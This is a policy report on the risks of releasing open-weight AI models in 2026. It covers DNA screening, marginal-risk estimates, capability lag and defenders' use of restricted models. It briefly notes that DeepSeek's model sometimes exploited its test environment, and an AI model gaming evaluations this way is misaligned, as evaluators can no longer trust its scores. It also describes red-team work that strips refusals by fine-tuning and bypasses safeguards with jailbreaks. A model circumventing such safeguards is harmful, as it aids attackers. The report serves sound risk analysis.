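1. The gang uses a model to look for a flaw in the hospital's remote-access software. The software's maker can search for flaws with the same kind of model, or pay outsiders to report them, and issue a patch.
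2. The gang looks for hospitals that have not installed the patch. A hospital that has installed it is safe from this flaw, so a great deal depends on how quickly hospitals act.
3. Once inside, the gang tries to reach the patient records. The hospital can keep them on a separate network, require a second proof of identity and watch for unusual activity.
4. The gang encrypts the records and demands payment. If the hospital has recent backups that the gang couldn't reach, it can restore the records and refuse to pay.
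5. The police trace the money and try to arrest the gang, which is difficult if its members live in a country that won't cooperate.

None of these measures requires control over the model. But while a few hundred companies make most of the world's gene-length DNA, every hospital has to protect its own network, often with old software and a small budget. Kapoor and Narayanan want help for such places, including AI-assisted tests of their defences and rewards for experts who report flaws.

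The White House's AI task force has made a more modest proposal. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a newsletter from a Washington think tank, it wants agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report flaws and incidents in good faith. That would remove one reason for companies to hide a break-in, but it would not fund patches.

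### How complete DNA screening is in 2026

Screening has two parts. Software compares the sequence in an order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks that the customer is legitimate. IFP says free tools make comparing sequences cheap. Checking customers used to be the expensive part, but a study IFP cites found that using AI cut the cost from $14.04 per customer to $1.18.

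Many large suppliers have screened voluntarily for over a decade, but others screen poorly or not at all. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Its methods were controversial, but IFP reports that several unpublished studies support the general finding. Sentinel Bio's staff, who wrote the IFP essay, had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to their shared office without being asked any questions.

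Their modelling suggests that raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% hardly helps, because an attacker can easily find one that doesn't. The benefit rises quickly once the share passes 50% to 60%, and they aim for more than 80% by 2030. They don't think every supplier has to screen, provided that attackers can't tell which ones do. They compare this to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. Theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it.

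On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new national policy on screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main rules, which take full effect in October 2027:

- Anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers.
- Certified suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
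- New benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse jobs that such software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years.

The policy leaves large gaps. It does not cover laboratories, companies or individuals who use private money. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports several experts' concerns. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover the many synthesizers already in use. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries about fragments below the 50-nucleotide limit. Even Monrad and colleagues, who campaign for screening, agree that new assembly techniques mean screening gene-length orders is not enough by itself, and add that AI agents may be able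 to defeat many current screening methods. Outside defences therefore have to improve as the models available to attackers do.

Certification may also reduce the uncertainty that Sentinel Bio relies on. Researchers with federal grants have to know which suppliers are certified, and an attacker could presumably find out too. Uncertified suppliers might still screen, but an attacker would know to try them first.

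According to the IFP essay, 33% of suppliers of gene-length DNA are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. As of June, the EU had included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, Britain had made mandatory screening a priority and New Zealand had introduced a bill. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks American rules may spread because foreign suppliers want American customers. At least one German supplier has adopted better screening for this reason.

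Two bills in Congress could extend mandatory screening to private buyers in the United States. People on both sides of the argument about open weights support the idea. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

### The powers that outside defences need

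One objection is that these defences are gatekeeping too. Under the November policy, NIST maintains the list of dangerous sequences, suppliers keep records for at least eight years, and the FBI can receive reports about customers. Someone who doesn't trust a government agency with AI models might reasonably not trust it with a record of who ordered which DNA.

Kapoor and Narayanan name three marks of what they call extraordinary intervention. It acts on harm that people expect but have not yet seen, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. DNA screening has all three to some degree. IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, the costs fall on suppliers and honest customers, and the November policy rests on an executive order.

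The more important difference is how much each decision covers. An agency that blocks a model's release blocks every use of it, including translation and vaccine research. A supplier that refuses an order stops one purchase, and the customer can explain the order's purpose and continue with other work. If the supplier wrongly accepts an order, the police may still be able to trace the buyer through its records, but nobody can retrieve a model's weights after wrongly approving their release. Patching requires even less authority, because software makers and hospitals can do it without anyone's permission.

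But these powers can grow. Sentinel Bio wants screening to cover ever shorter fragments, and checks to cover more machines and laboratories. Hopkins lists capture by industry among the risks. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a think-tank paper, calls that worry largely unpersuasive because many companies compete and screening tools are cheap.

For now, weak authorities may be a bigger problem than overbearing ones. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government is not known for managing this well. The November policy gives NIST a lot to do in a short time, but Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that its funding was uncertain, as 王 reports. At the end of 2026, Americans using private money can still order DNA from suppliers that no federal rule requires to screen orders. A developer that relies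 on outside defences to justify a release should therefore count only those already working.

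## How much misuse a release adds

Outside defences have to improve only if a release gives attackers something new. If a model helps a poisoner no more than a library and last year's models do, publishing it doesn't change what DNA suppliers have to do. Supporters of open release tend to think that most releases add little, while supporters of release approval think that one will eventually add a lot and that nobody will know which without testing.

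Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. As a subtraction, it is

marginal risk = expected harm with the weights public − expected harm without

The misuse a release adds is the misuse that happens with it minus the misuse that would have happened without it, so a mistake in the second estimate changes the answer as much as a mistake in the first. People will overestimate what the release adds if they forget that a similar model is already available to download. They will underestimate it if they assume that criminals can freely use the best closed models, because filters stop many criminals from doing so.

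### The framework of 2024

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues thought the existing research was too thin to settle the argument over open-weight release, so they set out a procedure for estimating marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Some of them worked for organisations that publish open-weight models, including Meta and EleutherAI, but people on either side of the argument can use the procedure.

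1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, since finding flaws in software and writing malware need separate analyses.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning the harm people already do without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences against it.
4. Work out what the release adds, given that risk and those defences.

Two further steps ask how easily people could build new defences, and what the estimate takes for granted.

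Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. One, on targeted phishing, left out existing defences, such as the filters that catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it. Because of these gaps, none of the six could show on its own that open-weight models had made misuse worse, though the gaps did not prove the studies wrong.

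Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, but low for finding flaws in software. They argued that automated tools for finding flaws tend to favour defenders, an argument Narayanan and Kapoor repeated in 2025, and they knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open-weight model for this work. Their judgement explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not change the balance much. The models of 2026 are far better at hacking than those of early 2024, so the software estimate needs to be redone, though the same method still works.

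A developer cannot use the procedure alone to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits. It also covers only threats that somebody has already thought of.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

Before 2025, developers of open-weight models usually estimated possible harm by how often the model refused dangerous requests. This rate is nearly irrelevant for a downloaded model, because an attacker can remove the refusals for a few dollars. Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. gpt-oss scored zero on a test of long written answers about biological threats because it refused to answer, but a copy that OpenAI had retrained scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%.

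The UK AI Security Institute recommends full-access audits, in which auditors get the weights and can modify the model, because question-and-answer testing does not let them assess what a modified version could do. The institute calls worst-case testing after hostile fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases, and names full-access audits and data filtering as two of the most important techniques it reviewed. The audit must happen before publication to affect the release decision. Once the weights are public, anyone can modify the model, including the people the audit was meant to guard against.

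### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI considered two kinds of risk. The absolute risk was that attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking. Under OpenAI's policy, a model counts as High in biology if it gives novices enough extra help to create known biological threats. The marginal risk was that the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

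*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to estimate how much misuse a release could add. The researchers imagined an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain a model extensively but could not build one as good from scratch. They played this attacker using OpenAI's own training methods, producing a version that hardly ever refused requests, then others made as capable as possible at biology or hacking. Removing the refusals did not noticeably reduce the model's general ability.

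They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, they used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, to approximate what a skilled person might get from the public version with jailbreaks. OpenAI had judged o3 below High.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on the other three internal tests. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but often by a small margin. It roughly tied with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, scored slightly above DeepSeek's model at spotting errors in laboratory protocols, and was clearly ahead only on a new test of troubleshooting experiments. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, helped run four more tests. On average across those four, the retrained model did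 about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open-weight models, though an attacker could. The rivals' worst case is therefore probably worse than the one they measured, and releasing gpt-oss probably adds less risk than they estimated. They may also have underestimated the absolute risk, because they had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and did not try adding back the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's training data.

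Retraining hardly improved the model's hacking. Its slight gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, neither model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from poor general working habits, such as giving up on promising approaches too soon, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily in such skills. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts may be practical for someone studying a program in private, but would probably set off alarms on a live network.

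The study also explains why filtering the training data for gpt-oss had disappointing results. Besides filtering out hazardous material, OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. After they trained both to comply, the two did about equally well in biology. The comparison is indirect, because the models differed in other ways too. But halving the datasets still left a lot of biology text, while *Deep Ignorance* got its much better results by removing nearly everything on a narrower subject.

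OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and their findings contributed to the decision to publish.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in government tests

Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek, the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models of 2026, do not appear to have published comparable studies of tampered versions. Governments and other evaluators have tested the models, most thoroughly for hacking, but almost always with the developer's training intact.

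The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model's release. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two main tests of hacking ability. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from it. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

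| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as probably the best open-weight model for hacking at the time, but well behind the best closed models. CAISI tested the closed models with their external filters switched off to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers would have used them with the filters on, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. This comparison therefore overstates what a criminal could get from the closed models, and so understates what GLM-5.2 added.

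GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when they used jailbreaks that had worked on other models. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve similar work without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The biology test measured willingness to answer and level of detail, not whether the answers were correct.

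CAISI had downloaded the weights and run the model on its own servers, so it could have removed the refusals. It chose not to, and describes its results on safeguards as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Testers had a chance to report on Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public, because Moonshot began offering the model as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in this round of testing. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, which the strongest models achieved for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

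The two institutes also had it attack a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert.

| | Average step reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Strongest US models | 28.5 | Up to 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking a simulated network. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if somebody gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a path for the attacker, so the result doesn't apply to a well-run company, though it might apply to a small hospital.

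### GLM-5.3 and the limits of testing a model as shipped

Z.AI held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model during two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI acknowledges that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and reports scores more than double GLM-5.2's on tests of building attacks. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

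Irregular, a company that tests AI security, tested the model on 13 multi-stage cyberattacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 is about as capable at cyber tasks as the best closed models were half a year earlier.

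Z.AI attributes all of these gains to further training of the same base model it used for GLM-5.2. So when CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in July, the base model could already have reached roughly twice that score with the right training. An attacker would have needed something like Z.AI's skill and computing power to do this, which probably rules out criminal gangs but not governments. By contrast, OpenAI trained gpt-oss hard for hacking and gained almost nothing. The gap between what a model can do at release and what it could do after further training evidently varies widely, so a tester can't estimate it for one model from the result for another.

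*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an obvious interest in this result, although CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits is consistent with it. The bypass rate matters for people who use GLM-5.3 unmodified, but even a much lower rate would have made little difference to someone prepared to modify the weights.

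### Conflicting results for DeepSeek

DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) but had no say in the findings. The assessment covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found its dangerous abilities below the best open-weight level in every area. The model could help a user find and exploit security flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might help with tasks such as working out why an experiment had failed.

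On those results, the release added little that people could not already download. Concordia AI was more worried about the safeguards. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Additional guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, but only for copies whose host keeps them on. Concordia AI tested the model through an interface and did not modify the weights, so even its results without the added guardrails are for a model that still has its trained refusals.

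Vals, a company that measures AI abilities, reached a more alarming conclusion about hacking. It found DeepSeek's model only slightly behind Daybreak, an OpenAI hacking model with restricted access, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026). This seems to conflict with Concordia AI's evaluation, which ranked DeepSeek's model below other open-weight ones. The two evaluators may have tested different versions or set different kinds of task. Concordia AI also noticed that the model sometimes looked up answers or exploited the test environment, which can distort a score. A regulator who relied on Vals' evaluation would have reached a different decision from one who relied on Concordia AI's.

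### When each release adds only a little

In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could sometimes complete one on a different simulated network, and GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. The comparison across networks is rough, but the change is large. Yet any developer along the way could have pointed to a recent model nearly as good as its own.

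Suppose a rule allowed any release that scored no more than 5 points above the best open-weight model. Six successive releases could each pass the rule and together raise the best open-weight score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could push open-weight models to High capability without any single release making a clear jump, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

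Marginal risk is the right measure of what one release does, but a poor guide to how much danger a society has accepted over several years. Each developer can fairly say that withholding its own model would not bring back the old baseline, and the baseline rises as developers release models on that reasoning.

The choice of baseline can also make a rule stricter or looser than it sounds. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills. It said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). If that frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could release a model far more dangerous than any other open-weight model and still meet that aim. OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss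 was stricter, because it compared the model with other open-weight ones. Moonshot's filtering may have removed more hacking ability than its stated aim requires, but only a test on modified weights could establish how much an attacker could still get from the model.

### Sexual abuse imagery

Tests measure what a model could do for an attacker, but records of actual misuse are much patchier and are strongest for sexual imagery. Casper and colleagues draw partly on the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet. They report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of this kind.

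Kapoor and colleagues' steps help separate what open weights added from what existed before. People had long used photo-editing software to make fake sexual images of others. A bot on the messaging service Telegram, using an older technique, had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The main defence was for websites to take the images down, sometimes with help from a non-profit that coordinates removals.

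Open-weight image models made this easier than the older tools had. Someone can adapt a model to depict a particular person, and once that version is available, people with no technical skill can use it. Many of the models run on a phone or a laptop. The company behind a closed image service can block such requests. People do get round the blocks, but they have to keep doing so on a service the company can monitor.

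By 2024, there had been several incidents with identifiable victims. Kapoor and colleagues, though broadly sympathetic to open release, found a serious marginal risk here. They thought it was too late to stop general image models from spreading, but feasible and warranted to act against versions tailored for abuse and against the images themselves.

### Modified text models

For text, the most visible record is the supply of altered models, such as the thousands on Hugging Face. This supply does not show how many people misuse them, since people also want such models for fiction or security work. Download counts have the same limitation and also miss private copies.

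Casper and colleagues also cite research that found model versions fine-tuned for malicious tasks. These are better evidence of intent, at least on the part of whoever made them. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors as a growing risk that policy does not yet adequately address. But nobody has information comparable to a closed provider's logs on how criminals and extremists use open-weight models.

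Abuse images are an exception because they circulate, so investigators can examine them. After a ransom attack, a hospital's staff can see what the intruder did on its network, but they usually can't tell which model, if any, helped to plan it. If a terrorist asks a downloaded model about pathogens and then gives up, the attempt may leave no trace outside that person's computer.

### Comparing the records with those of closed models

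Criminals misuse closed models too. Wallace and colleagues cite OpenAI's reports of hostile groups using language models to write phishing messages or exploits. OpenAI can report this misuse because it can see its customers' requests. The record on open-weight models is thin, so comparing the two records does not show which kind of model attracts more misuse.

The number of known cases is roughly the number of actual cases multiplied by the chance of detecting each one. In a hypothetical example, a closed provider might detect 40% of the misuse of its model, while outsiders detect 1% of the misuse of an open-weight model.

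| | Known cases | Chance of detection | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 80 | 40% | 200 |
| Open-weight model | 5 | 1% | 500 |

The closed model has 16 times as many known cases but fewer actual ones. Nobody knows the real chances of detection, even for closed models. Kapoor and colleagues note that a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether the customer means to repair the program or attack it. Even perfect counts would overstate how much misuse the release added, because some of the 500 cases would have happened without it, with a closed model or no model at all.

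An open-weight release probably adds little misuse in phishing. A closed model can write a plausible email from an innocent-sounding request, so a criminal gains little from a model that doesn't refuse, and the recipient's spam filter works the same way whichever model wrote the email. A release adds a lot of misuse in sexual imagery, because closed services can refuse to make the images the person wants.

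Hacking falls somewhere between the two and is changing fastest. In late 2026, an attacker can try to get past the filters on a stronger closed model and risk losing the account, or download GLM-5.3, a weaker model, and use it unobserved. The download helps attackers more when the filters on closed models block more of their attempts, so better safeguards on closed models increase the marginal risk of releasing the same open-weight model.

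## How much time withholding buys and whether defenders can use it

If a developer keeps a dangerous model private, another developer will probably publish an equally good one before long. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Withholding the weights delays public access to that ability by roughly this long, and the delay is most valuable if defenders use it.

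### How researchers measure the lag

The usual method is to take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did at least as well on the same test, and count the months between their releases:

lag = D − T

Here D is the open-weight model's release date, and T is the date when a closed model first reached its score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag measures how much earlier a closed model had reached GLM-5.2's score, not how much closed models had improved since. A sudden jump by a closed model increases the lag only if months pass and no open-weight model matches it.

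Government testers have also measured how far GLM-5.2 lags behind the frontier, including the UK AI Security Institute in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Their results range from four months to nearly seven.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
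| Hacking overall, CAISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| General ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Attack on a simulated network, AISI | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

Each of AISI's short tasks tests a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code, while attacking a network requires a long plan. AISI gives its network result less weight because it has few network tests. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls partway through an attack lacks hacking skill or just the ability to keep going.

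The post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. If developers of open-weight models do this more than developers of closed models, public benchmarks will understate the lag.

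The commonly quoted lag of 6 to 12 months for open-weight models may be out of date. AISI measured a lag in hacking of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026. For general ability, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of 4 months between January and May 2026. The most recent estimate for hacking, from 16 October in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is that GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind. That is at the top of AISI's 2026 range, but the two groups use different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has started to grow again.

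None of these figures accounts for price. A full attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help if the model occasionally succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

### How distillation shortens the lag

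A developer can catch up faster by distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of tasks. This saves much of the expensive work of finding out how to produce good answers. In his July post on Anthropic's site, Amodei writes that distillation takes far less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models, but Axios reported that the US government was also worried enough about alleged distillation to consider sanctions against Chinese companies.

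Distillation requires access to the stronger model. When only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, most would-be copiers could not collect its answers, so restricting a model can lengthen the lag as well as prevent direct misuse. Refusals probably help too, because a model that declines to write attacks gives a copier few examples to learn from. This may partly explain why Kimi K3 came close to the American models in general ability but not in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as an explanation for the model's hacking results.

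But a developer can improve a model's hacking without a stronger model to copy. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI let GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. A program can often check whether an attack has worked, so the model can learn by trial and error. Z.AI more than doubled its models' scores on tests of building attacks within two months of releasing GLM-5.2. A crackdown on distillation would therefore probably lengthen the lag less in hacking than in subjects like biology, where checking an answer may require an expert or a laboratory.

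### Whether any open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public because, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

People who claim that an open-weight model has caught up with Mythos Preview don't always say which version they mean. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic had an early version, very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and a much stronger one from April that it gave to its partners. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second network that no model had completed before in 3 of 10.

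GLM-5.2 was the first model claimed to match Mythos Preview. SecureWorld's *Alert* presented the two as equal at finding bugs and concluded that restricting Mythos had failed to slow adversaries down. CAISI's results don't support that conclusion for hacking as a whole, because GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview at building attacks.

In July, Kimi K3 was better but still clearly behind. It completed "The Last Ones" in only one of 10 attempts in tests by UK AISI and CAISI, and it built none of the most serious attacks on Chrome's software.

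GLM-5.3 came closest, scoring 84.5% in Z.AI's own tests on CyberGym, which measures how well a model can find known flaws. That score beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but GLM-5.3 trailed both on ExploitBench, which requires building an attack. If GLM-5.3, released in August, lags closed models by Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months, it is level with those of January or February, which predate Mythos Preview.

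GLM-5.3 can nevertheless do some of the work that made Mythos Preview alarming. Epoch AI used it to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox patches. The two experiments used different patches, so they don't show which model is better, but an attacker who only wants to turn patches into attacks may not need the better model.

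As of the end of October 2026, no independent test appears to show an open-weight model matching the April version of Mythos Preview in every area. The main evidence to the contrary is Vals' finding that DeepSeek's August model was only slightly behind a restricted OpenAI hacking model, but Concordia AI's tests contradict that finding. If no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by then, defenders had more than six months before anyone could download an equivalent.

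By then, closed models had advanced further. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a hardened company network that the institute built with no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

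AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards, so ordinary customers could not expect the same result. The safeguards would give little protection if the model were open-weight, because anyone could remove them. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra will appear between spring and summer 2027. However, AISI warned in July that past lags do not predict whether open-weight models will keep up with sudden jumps. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

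### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything like it. About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software received the model in the first weeks, and by 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

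Outsiders can check only part of this work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that flaws which partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software do not appear in the public record. That record covers open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
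| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without the outside firms' review, so some of them may be false alarms.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reached a harsher verdict. He counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws, and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic recorded nearly 12,000 new findings between September and November but only 15 new fixes.

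Cornelißen traces the difference to how Anthropic counts. The 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic, and only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The trend also looks better on the broader count, which was 421 in early September according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). By that count, maintainers fixed about 208 flaws in two months, not 15. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the model that found them, so neither is neutral.

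Even by the more favorable count, fixes are far too slow. At about 100 a month, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the remaining reports, assuming all of them are real and nobody finds more.

### Why finding flaws outruns fixing them

Anthropic can search for flaws faster by running more copies of a model. Repairing the flaws still takes people, and in open-source software many of them are volunteers. Somebody has to reproduce the flaw, check that nobody has already fixed it, judge how serious it is and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a patch that doesn't break anything else. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly.

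Anthropic's checks also became a bottleneck. In October it launched a service that scans a project at its maintainers' request but leaves them to sort through the results, though they have the least time to do it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six had low severity. Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, so Claude's ratings don't help much in deciding what to fix first.

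Companies can patch their own code faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool, which used a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Slower defenders therefore mainly lack staff and money, which delaying a release longer would not provide by itself.

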